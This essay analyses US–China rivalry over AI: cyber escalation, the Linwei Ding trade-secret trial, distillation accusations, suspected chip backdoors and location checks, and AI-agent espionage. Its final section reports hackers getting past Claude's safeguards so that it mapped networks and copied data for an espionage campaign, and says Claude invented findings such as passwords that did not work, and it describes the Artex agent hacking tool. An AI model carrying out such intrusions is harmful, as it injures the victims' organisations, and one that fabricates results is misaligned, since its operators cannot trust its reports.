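Healey and Jervis make a stronger case than those who find cyber operations calming in general. Healey and Jervis date the period of relative stability from the end of the Cold War in 1991, and all of DCID's data fall within it. The United States and China neither fought a war nor came close to one between 2000 and 2020. Data from those years show that hacking is compatible with peace when neither side wants a war, but they are weak evidence about a crisis over Taiwan, or one in which a government believes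 that its rival is months from a decisive lead in AI.

### Does AI remove the limits?

In *The End of the Gray Zone?*, Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue that cyber attacks have been weak because people had to carry them out. A team of hackers can study only a limited number of targets, and its work is wasted when a target changes its software. AI agents could watch many networks at once, find new ways in as old ones close and attack them all on the same day. Maschmeyer's trade-off would ease or even disappear.

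One proposal is to compare the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. If attackers can disable five control systems a day and defenders can repair eight, outages stay short and the attack achieves little. If AI lets the attackers disable 20 a day while repairs stay at eight, the number out of action grows by 12 a day and reaches 84 after a week. Although each outage is temporary, the country as a whole cannot recover while the attack continues.

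AI helps defenders too. In the 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 86% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in critical software, up from 37% a year earlier, and fixed 68%. Bahrami and colleagues still expect attackers to gain more for now, because an attacker needs only one way in and can use AI without compliance approval, while a water company may take years to install a new defence. This argument is convincing for water companies but less so for AI developers, who can use their own best models for defence before anyone else has them.

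Their evidence that AI has already changed state conflict is weaker. As of March 2026 they knew of no complete public example of a strategic cyber campaign run with AI. Their strongest case is Israel's hacking of Iran, which included attacks that disabled about 80% of Iran's petrol stations in October 2021 and about 70% in December 2023. They credit AI with helping Israel keep hidden access to so many targets, but the 2021 attack predates today's AI agents. In June 2025, four to five days after Israel began bombing Iran, hackers destroyed data at an Iranian bank and $90 million held by a cryptocurrency exchange, so these attacks did not start the war.

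AI therefore directly weakens the explanations of restraint based on labour, speed and unreliable access. It may also make a state more willing to sacrifice a source of intelligence, if AI can quickly find another way in. But it does not make nuclear war less frightening or remove the advantage of stealing quietly instead of fighting.

The public's tolerance of cyber attacks is the most fragile restraint on escalation. Healey and Jervis think states find these attacks less threatening because they are covert and temporary and do not kill. If AI allows attacks that keep a city's water off for a month, people will probably stop seeing them as a mild alternative to bombing. Attackers may not realise this in time, given that players in Schneider's game readily assumed hacking was the safer choice.

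### Losing trust without going to war

Two states can steadily lose trust in what the other will do next even while the level of violence between them stays low. In 2014, for instance, China suspended its working group on hacking with the United States, which left the two governments without that forum but would not appear in a count of cyber retaliation.

The same can happen in AI. A government that suspects a rival of stealing its models can restrict exports, expel researchers, classify more of its work or refuse to discuss safety. These steps are far short of war, but together they could make it very hard to agree on limits to dangerous AI, since each government would have to believe the other's reports or let in its inspectors. A state that has found hackers in its networks will suspect inspectors of spying too, as Iran did when it accused saboteurs of using the IAEA's cameras.

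Countries that distrust each other can still reach agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union spied on each other throughout the Cold War, yet in 1972 they agreed to limit their nuclear missiles. They could do so because each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with that monitoring. Satellites cannot check AI training like this. Until governments have another method, an AI agreement would need more trust than the missile limits did, and years of hacking have reduced trust between the United States and China.

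## Theft of AI know-how by insiders and by distillation

A company or a state can acquire a rival's AI technology without breaking into its network. An employee can copy files he is authorized to read, and a developer can train its own model on answers it buys from a stronger model. American officials describe both as Chinese theft. In the main disputes of 2026, there is much more public evidence about particular people and companies than about the Chinese government.

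### What Linwei Ding copied

Linwei Ding, a software engineer born in China, joined Google in California in 2019 and worked on the data centres where it trains AI models. In May 2022 he began copying internal documents to a personal cloud account. By the following spring he had copied 1,255 of them, about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors said that about 2,400 of those pages contained 105 Google trade secrets.

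The secrets concerned how to make thousands of chips work as one machine. A large AI model does not fit on a single chip, so engineers divide the work among many chips that constantly exchange results. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists the design of Google's own AI chips, the software that chips use to communicate, the software that coordinates a whole cluster, and a custom network card. The charges did not concern model weights.

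Ding was looking for a job in China when Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, offered him the post of chief technology officer in June 2022. That August its chairman asked him about Google's internal library and whether any confidentiality rules applied. Ding replied that the rules covered the documents but not the knowledge of an employee who had left, according to an account of the trial in The Wire China. He was partly right, since an engineer may take general skill and experience to a new employer, but a specific trade secret remains protected even if he has memorized it.

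In 2023 Ding founded his own company, Zhisuan. That November, while still a Google employee, he told an investors' event in Beijing that he would replicate Google's system and improve on it.

### How Google missed it

Google did not notice the copying for more than 18 months. In early December 2023 its security staff saw that Ding had moved 66 files to his personal account, and an investigator called him. Ding, who was in China raising money, said he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents. The investigator closed the case. Three weeks later someone outside the company told Google about the investors' event, and Google cut off Ding's access about an hour later. The FBI searched his house on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

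Google missed the theft partly because its tracking software recorded six million uploads and downloads a day, and because Ding's way of copying removed the labels that would have marked the text as internal. The company also failed to notice that his laptop was in China while an intern was swiping Ding's badge in California. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who follows such cases, called Google's work on insider threats "horrific". Ding used permissions that Google had given him, and he went unnoticed for longer than the Shanghai hackers whom Mandiant exposed in 2013 usually kept access to a network.

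### What the trial showed about the Chinese state

On 29 January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official called the verdict the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. Reuters' *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports that on 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage counts but let the theft convictions stand.

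Under American law, stealing a trade secret becomes economic espionage if the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Chhabria had ruled earlier that the foreign government need not have sponsored the theft, Courthouse News reported. To prove espionage as well as theft, prosecutors therefore had to show only what Ding intended or knew when he took the files.

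The timing weakened the prosecution's case, because Ding made the uploads between May 2022 and April 2023 and his known dealings with state bodies began only that autumn. A state-owned company in Shanghai discussed investing 10 million yuan in Zhisuan, and he met officials of a government-sponsored technology zone in Chongqing. He also applied to a Shanghai talent programme, saying he would help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. Prosecutors argued that he had planned to work with the state from the start, but Chhabria found too little evidence of this. He wrote that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as writing that by late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

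In December 2023, after those contacts had begun, Ding downloaded the files to his own computer. Chhabria told prosecutors that they had not presented this download to the jury as a theft, so his ruling depended on what Ding intended during the earlier uploads. Ding might not have been acquitted if prosecutors had argued that the download was itself a theft.

Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding sent the files to anyone or opened them again after uploading them. His lawyer stressed this in closing arguments, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). A defence expert thought it "very implausible" that anyone could rebuild Google's system from the documents. The trial showed that state bodies took an interest in a company that openly advertised Google's technology, but not that anyone in the Chinese government had asked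 for the theft or known of it.

Prosecutors wanted a prison term of almost six years and the defence wanted home confinement, according to *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* (Atkins, 2026). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to just under one year in prison and ordered more than $189,000 in restitution. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reported that Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort". Twelve days earlier, in the acquittal ruling, he had found it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (Atkins, 2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the acquittal.

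On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (the start-up incubator that had held the investors' event) and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reported that MiraclePlus denied investing. The Wire China describes a signed agreement from November 2023 that gave MiraclePlus 7% of the company, so MiraclePlus may have agreed to invest but never paid. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious", promised unspecified "necessary measures" and said that China's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

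The State Department could impose sanctions without convincing a jury or showing that Ding had meant to help the Chinese government. The sanctions still turned his case into a dispute between the two governments, two months after an American judge had found the link to Beijing unproven. In April 2025 the same judge had said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case over another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Chinese officials could cite that remark to support their claim that such prosecutions are political.

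### What distillation transfers

Google kept Ding's documents secret, but distillation uses the output of AI models, which companies sell. The developer adjusts the weights of its own model, called the student, to make it more likely to give the same answers as a stronger model, called the teacher. The teacher can also write out its reasoning step by step, grade the student's attempts, or supply thousands of new tasks for it to practise on.

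The student learns from samples of the teacher's behaviour and does not become a copy of it.

| | Stolen weights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| What the taker gets | The complete model | A set of answers |
| Abilities the taker never asked about | Included | Mostly missing |
| Further work needed | Chips and software to run the model | A capable model to start from, and more training |
| Safeguards | Some are in the weights, but the thief can train them away | The student has few unless its developer adds them |
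| When the victim releases a better model | The thief must steal again | The developer can start questioning the new one |

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published a good example of legitimate distillation in January 2025. It trained smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its own reasoning models. The smaller models became much better at mathematics and programming but remained weaker overall than R1, DeepSeek's best reasoning model at the time.

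### The American accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) makes the most detailed public accusation. It accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with the model Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and its terms of service forbid this use.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the company was after |
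|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, programming, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and answers on political topics that would satisfy Chinese censors |

DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the total. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic detected it. It moved almost half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

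Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched data attached to Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. If this is right, it is more precise than most attributions of hacking, which seldom name individuals. But Anthropic has not published the underlying records, and it competes with all three companies. It also supports limits on selling advanced chips to China and argues that its findings strengthen the case for them. OpenAI, another competitor, told members of Congress the same month that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models, according to Defense One (2026).

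The White House took up the charge on 23 April 2026, in a memorandum by Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. He accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation, as Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reported. He named no company. Kratsios wrote that distilled models can seem comparable to the originals on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, and that their makers can strip out security protections, according to ASIS International. He also argued that developers who build on such "fragile foundations" should have little confidence in the results, as quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On this account, the copies are inferior but still a commercial threat, which is possible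 if customers choose models by price and benchmark score.

A day before the memorandum, a House of Representatives committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would create a public list of those responsible for such campaigns and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and the FBI went further than the White House and accused six Chinese companies by name, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

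### China's answer

By July American officials were publicly discussing investigations and sanctions. China's Ministry of Commerce replied on July 27th that the charges had no basis in fact or law and were "a typical form of AI hegemonism". It said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and that large multinationals called distillation a widely used technique. It added that nearly 200 American start-ups had urged Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open-source models. The ministry threatened "all necessary measures" against any action that caused substantive harm to China's interests, but also asked for more dialogue on AI.

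Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had made a similar case in talks in July, defending distillation as a standard technique. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Washington has turned a technical dispute into a matter of technology control because it is uneasy about China's progress, especially its open-source models.

China is right that distillation is common, but the dispute is about permission. DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows others, including American companies, to distil it, whereas Anthropic's terms forbid distilling its models. The ministry could have made a stronger complaint of a double standard by pointing out that American developers trained their own models on huge amounts of writing without asking the people who wrote it. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had taken from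 pirate libraries.

The ministry also pointed out that leading Chinese models appear very soon after American ones, and that some are ahead in certain abilities. Close release dates are weak evidence of original work, because a developer can distil an older American model or add a late round of training. MiniMax needed only a day to switch to a new source. A lead in some ability is better evidence, because a model trained only to imitate another would have trouble surpassing it.

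### How much of China's progress does it explain?

Estimates of how much distillation has helped Chinese developers vary with the interests of those who make them. Anthropic says the three companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. A Just Security commentary on the same disclosures concludes that China's apparent gains in efficiency did not come from engineering alone. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told the agency it was one factor among several.

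Outsiders cannot directly measure how much distillation helps Chinese models. The proper test would be to train the same model twice, with and without answers from American models, and only the Chinese companies could do that.

If the 16.5 million answers Anthropic counted averaged 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a plausible length assumed here for illustration, they would total about 33 billion tokens. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens, almost 450 times as many. Answers from Claude could therefore not have replaced the basic training in which a model acquires its general knowledge of language and the world.

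These exchanges could have mattered a lot in the later stages of training, when a model learns to reason, write programs and use tools, because those stages need far fewer examples. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are 16 times the number of examples that DeepSeek used to improve its small models in 2025, while the 150,000 that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek are less than a fifth of that number. Claude may therefore have helped MiniMax's programming tools considerably and DeepSeek's models much less. These figures cover only what Anthropic detected on its own service, so the Chinese companies may have obtained more from other American models.

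This evidence suggests that distillation is one factor among several in narrowing the American lead, rather than the main one. Distillation cannot supply the model that a developer starts from or the skill to train it on scarce chips. It is also more useful for catching up than for overtaking, because the teacher model has to exist first. Even so, it may have shortened the American lead in particular products by months, which matters a lot in this industry.

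### Is a breach of the terms of service espionage?

The press reported Kratsios's memorandum as a spying story. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) describes foreign entities "cracking into" American networks, which distillation does not require. It is also doubtful that distillation involves much secrecy. A company that distils a competitor's model may hide its identity, but it receives answers that the competitor also sells to other customers.

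American trade-secret law allows reverse engineering, which means studying a product to learn how it works, but forbids obtaining a secret through misrepresentation, such as the use of a fraudulent account. Whether the buyer obtained a secret at all is a harder question. An ordinary answer hardly qualifies, but the hidden reasoning behind it is more likely to, because developers often withhold it. Anthropic says that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's hidden reasoning.

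Even if a court found theft, economic espionage would also require an intent to benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors failed to prove that intent against Ding, although they had internal files, private messages and an application to a government programme. Proving it against a company that wants to sell a better product would probably be harder. On the public evidence, the campaigns look like breach of contract and fraud. They would be espionage if the Chinese state had directed them, but Anthropic has not claimed that it did.

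One reply is that the consequences of distillation matter more than whether it is called spying. Anthropic warns that Chinese companies can pass distilled abilities to the army and the intelligence services without the original safeguards. This is a serious argument for controlling access to the strongest models, but it does not show that distillation is spying, because the same concern applies equally to abilities that Chinese companies develop themselves.

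Calling distillation espionage rather than a breach of contract changes the response to it. A company that alleges a breach of contract can close accounts and sue, but it must prove its case to win. A government that alleges espionage can impose sanctions on much less public evidence, and the other government then treats the matter as an attack on its industry, as China did in July. If Washington already describes buying a model's answers as industrial-scale theft, it will also struggle to signal that stealing the model's weights would be far worse.

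Treating distillation as a security threat could also weaken the distinction that the United States drew before the 2015 agreement between spying for national security and spying to help American companies, which it insisted its agencies did not do. Kratsios has promised to share intelligence about distillation with American AI developers. An agency could warn them without passing on their competitors' secrets, but to learn who is distilling whose model, it might have to read Chinese AI companies' internal messages, which would also reveal their research and release plans. The Chinese government would have little reason to believe that the agency shared only the warnings with American developers.

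AI companies can do a lot to counter distillation without accusing a state, using measures that would work equally well against an American competitor. Anthropic has tightened its checks on new accounts, built tools to recognise the patterns of large-scale distillation, and begun sharing technical signs of it with other developers and cloud providers. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for ordinary customers.

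## Suspicion of hidden controls in AI chips and data-centre parts

The United States and China compete in AI partly with equipment they buy from each other. Chinese companies train many of their best models on chips from the American company Nvidia, while American data centres use Chinese transformers, generators and other parts. Each government fears that the other could use hidden controls in these products to spy on its AI projects or shut them down. Neither has published proof of a hidden control in an AI chip or a data centre, but intelligence agencies have tampered with other equipment often enough to make the fear reasonable.

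### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the US tightened its limits on chip exports in late 2023. In April 2025 the US government stopped H20 sales by requiring a licence, and in July it promised to let them resume. Fortune (2025) reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia on 31 July to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip. A backdoor is a hidden way into a device that bypasses its owner's control.

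The regulator gave two reasons for summoning Nvidia, according to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025). It said that American lawmakers had called for location tracking in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was already mature. The regulator did not name the experts or publish any technical findings. The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper, reported that People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, demanded "convincing security proofs" from Nvidia.

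Nvidia denied that its chips contain hidden controls. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it argues that a hardwired off switch would be a permanent flaw for hackers to exploit, unlike optional software that the customer controls, such as a phone's "find my phone" feature. It also cites the 1993 Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the NSA promoted and in which researchers soon found serious flaws.

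The Chinese regulator was right about tracking, since researchers had already demonstrated a simple location check on Nvidia's H100, a close relative of the H20. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that by December 2025 Nvidia had privately demonstrated its own version, optional software that uses security features built into its chips. But nobody has publicly shown that Nvidia or the US government could switch off an H20.

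China also had a commercial motive, because a security warning steers buyers towards Chinese chips. In August 2025 Chinese authorities sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). That emphasis suggests the security concern was also real, since the government would have had little reason to single out sensitive uses if it only wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers.

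### What a location check measures

The American proposal that the regulator complained about became the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. The bill would require location verification for exported AI chips but doesn't specify the method. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the leading candidate works by timing a signal.

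To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a random challenge. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key unique to that chip and returns it, and the server times the round trip. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 100 kilometres of distance. If a chip that should be in Malaysia answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip is not there or anywhere further north in China.

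A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location, because a busy network or an indirect route can delay a reply even from a nearby chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how timings from several servers narrow the estimate.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) warns that smugglers could delay a chip's replies to a location check, or use unusually fast private lines to make the chip appear closer than it is. Fast lines would fool a server that judges distance by ordinary internet delays, but a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from no more than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light in a vacuum. A smuggler could more simply keep the chip offline, so the check works only if someone investigates chips that fail to answer. The check is cheap,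 at less than $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers.

### Why a buyer cannot rule out an off switch

A location check and a remote off switch do different things with much the same equipment.

| | Location check | Remote off switch |
|---|---|---|
| What reaches the chip | A random challenge | An order to stop, or no renewal of its permission to run |
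| What the chip does | Signs the challenge and replies | Slows down or stops |
| What the outsider gains | A limit on how far away the chip can be | Control over the owner's computing |
| What it needs inside the chip | A secret key and the maker's low-level software | The same, plus a way to block the chip's work |

A buyer would struggle to find a hidden control. The H100 has about 80 billion transistors, and a dormant function shows no sign of its presence until it receives the right signal. Avellar and Grunewald expect manufacturers to add location checks through a software update, and a later update might add something else, so a clean inspection would not give lasting assurance. Some designs also combine location checks with limits on use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* discusses a chip that works out its own location and limits itself if it is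 in a forbidden country.

The owner can block remote commands by disconnecting the chips from outside networks, but this does not stop a timer built into the chip. Disconnecting them also blocks the location check, so the server cannot distinguish an honest owner who fears an off switch from a smuggler.

### Trackers, smugglers and the position in late 2026

Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported, citing unnamed people, that US authorities had been hiding location trackers in some shipments of AI servers. The Citizen carried the report as *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. The authorities chose shipments they thought likely to end up in China illegally. They usually hid the trackers in the packaging, but one 2024 shipment of Dell servers also had small trackers inside the machines. US Customs had used the same tactic in 1985, when it intercepted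 a crate of Hughes Aircraft equipment at a Houston airport under a search warrant. The trackers in the server shipments were separate devices and had nothing to do with the design of Nvidia's chips, but a Chinese buyer who finds one hidden in a server has little reason to trust the rest of the machine.

The main American argument for tracking chips is that it would help stop smuggling. Transformer reported a Financial Times estimate that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China illegally in three months of 2025. In 2026 prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers after the real servers had gone, and one allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. In March a House committee unanimously passed the Chip Security Act. By November the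 Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

Nvidia's position has changed under this pressure. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. According to Representative Gregory Meeks, quoted in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), Huang told lawmakers in a closed session on 1 December 2026 that some American AI chips had reached China in breach of the rules.

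Lawmakers also asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, and about Huang's relationship with one of its former executives, whom US intelligence reportedly identified as a Chinese spy. Huang denied giving her confidential information and said he had not believed she was a spy. The Justice Department had reached no conclusion about her by November, according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). China called the espionage allegations unfounded.

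The day before Huang's testimony, Nvidia announced that it would require AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of chips for US government audits. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. No one has shown that it can shut a chip down. But Nvidia had defended location software in 2025 as something customers chose to install, and the new requirement removes that choice for these companies.

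China has kept its own limits on American chips. In July 2026 officials told companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s, which are more powerful than the H20, if they applied and gave reasons. The total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Nvidia reported in August that China was restricting H200 sales that Washington had licensed, and has since stopped shipping the chip there, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026). In November Washington restricted the overseas data centres from which Chinese companies rent about 30% of their AI computing power, The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* reported.

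Chinese AI companies seem less worried about hidden controls than their government is. A rack of Nvidia's B300 chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy, sold for $2.8 million in China in October 2026, compared with about $600,000 elsewhere, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. A company that pays almost five times the normal price either doubts that anyone will switch the chips off or needs them badly enough to accept the risk. The government has more to lose, because the same switch could disable chips across the whole industry at once.

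### American fears about Chinese parts

American officials have similar worries about electrical equipment. The electronics that monitor and adjust a transformer could give an intruder a way in. The Wall Street Journal reported that in 2019 the US government took a Chinese transformer, which had arrived in Houston, to Sandia, a national laboratory. The government has never published the laboratory's findings. In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented radios in some Chinese solar inverters and batteries. A manufacturer might fit such a radio for remote maintenance, but an attacker could use it to switch the equipment off.

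*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) concludes that China could compromise many of the parts that American data centres depend on, for spying or sabotage. Harris and Harris, whose company Gladstone AI advises the US government, interviewed more than 100 people and visited a data centre with former special forces soldiers.

They claim that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year, TIME reported. If the data centre lost its value evenly over five years, the lost time would be worth $200 million to $400 million, at least 10,000 times the $20,000 cost. But the published version blacks out how the attack works, so outside engineers cannot check the figure or judge whether a simple repair would prevent the attack.

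Harris and Harris also report that attackers stole intellectual property from a leading American technology company's AI data centre, and that another attack targeted a component whose loss would have closed a data centre for months. They attribute both accounts to conversations with officials and data-centre operators, and do not name the companies or the component. They cite unnamed laboratory insiders as saying that foreign states were regularly stealing model weights. Outsiders cannot check that claim, and Harris and Harris overstate one example that can be checked. They write that a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, "siphoned" trade secrets to Chinese firms, but prosecutors at his trial offered no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone.

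Harris and Harris expect China to hold back replacement parts if it thinks the United States is close to building AI far beyond human ability. They would treat unexplained delays in delivering Chinese generators and transformers as a sign that this had begun. However, the data-centre boom already means waits of several years for many of these parts, so American officials could easily mistake a shortage for a hostile act. Harris and Harris also want any American project to disrupt its rivals' projects, which gives China a reason to fear American parts.

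### What intelligence agencies have done before

In March 2014 the New York Times and Der Spiegel reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen. The NSA wanted to find out whether the company worked with the Chinese army, and to learn how to exploit Huawei's equipment to spy on the networks of countries that bought it. American politicians were warning at the time that China might use the equipment for spying too.

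Two months later the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a 2010 NSA document describing how the agency's staff intercepted servers and routers on their way to chosen targets, opened the boxes at a secret site, installed hidden devices, and sent the equipment on. A photograph showed them opening a box from the American manufacturer Cisco. The method did not need the manufacturer's help, so Nvidia's denial may be sincere and still not reassure a Chinese buyer, because Nvidia cannot vouch for what happens to a server after it leaves the factory.

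Those operations were espionage, but purchased equipment can also be used for sabotage. In September 2024 Israel detonated thousands of pagers that it had secretly sold to Hezbollah through front companies. American fears also have a precedent. In 2018 Le Monde reported that computers at the African Union's headquarters, which China had built and equipped, had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China denied the report.

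### Monitoring an AI agreement

Governments that agreed to limit AI training would probably need to know how many advanced chips each had and where. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that methods developed for export controls could later serve this purpose. The technology might work well in that role, but China first encountered it as part of an American effort to keep China from getting chips.

Avellar and Grunewald mention a precedent from the 1990s, when UN inspectors installed remote-controlled cameras at missile test sites in Iraq. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying. In 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the system that relayed the cameras' pictures, without telling the UN, and had used it to listen to the Iraqi military.

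Even a monitoring system without hidden controls would collect dangerous information. A register of where a country keeps its AI chips would help inspectors check whether the country was respecting a limit, but a saboteur could also use it to choose which buildings to attack. The two governments could reduce this risk by having the system report only regional totals, though inspectors would then find it harder to detect a hidden data centre.

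The United States and China could also design the monitoring hardware together and let each side take apart chips chosen at random. This would make a backdoor in every chip hard to hide, but it would not rule out tampering with a few chips that nobody opened. The United States would have to accept the same hardware in its own data centres, and many officials already distrust Chinese transformers there.

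## Espionage carried out with AI agents

Most spying on a rival's networks is done without tampered chips, by people who patiently look for a way in, steal passwords and sort through what they find. Hackers have begun to hand much of this work to AI agents, which are language models connected to software tools so that they can plan a step, carry it out, read the result and choose the next one. In September 2025 hackers used an American company's model against about 30 organisations. In October 2026 another group used a free tool against more than 200 in eleven days. American companies attributed both campaigns to China.

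### The 2025 campaign using Claude

Anthropic disclosed the first campaign in November 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), its investigators noticed the activity in mid-September and spent ten days tracing it, closing accounts and warning victims. The company blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The targets were technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins, and the Wall Street Journal reported as many as four.

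The hackers got past Claude's safeguards and ran several copies of the model at once. A person chose each target. Claude then mapped the network and looked for a weakness, and a person approved the break-in. Once inside, Claude copied databases and sorted the contents by their value to an intelligence service, and a person decided which data to take out. In one example, Claude worked on the break-in for one to four hours, while its human operator spent two to ten minutes.

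Anthropic estimated from the pace and volume of requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. That figure measures effort, and the human operators still made the most important decisions: whom to attack, when to break in and what to steal.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which used up some of the time they had saved by using it.

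Anthropic's account is fairly strong evidence of what Claude did, because the model ran on the company's own service and left records there, but it is much weaker evidence of who gave the orders. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* (2025) reported that Anthropic had "high confidence" in Chinese government backing, but the company published no evidence for it and named no victims. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, praised the disclosure but asked how Anthropic had identified the group. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues hacking campaigns, says only that the culprit has a "likely China nexus". A Chinese embassy spokesman called the attribution "unfounded speculation".

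Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the story, since it recommended AI for cyber defence in the same document. But a company would gain little by inventing a case in which attackers used its own product to break into government agencies.

### Artex, from testing tool to weapon

In July 2026 a Chinese engineer using the name Autumn-27 published Artex on the code-sharing site GitHub. It was meant for penetration testing, in which security staff attack their own network to find its weaknesses. ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, later said that Artex had begun as an employee's personal project, according to Republic World's *China-Aligned Hackers Used AI Tool To Target Over 2,250 Cloud Environments Worldwide*. The developer condemned the misuse, denied any part in the attacks and withdrew the code on 8 October, but other people had already copied it. In November the company Infrawatch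 counted more than 130 variants, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026).

Artex is an AI hacking tool with no model of its own, so the user connects it to one, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek, and sets a target. Artex divides the job into goals, and some agents plan while others carry out the plan and report back. According to FBI findings described in International Business Times' *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026), attackers most often chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's.

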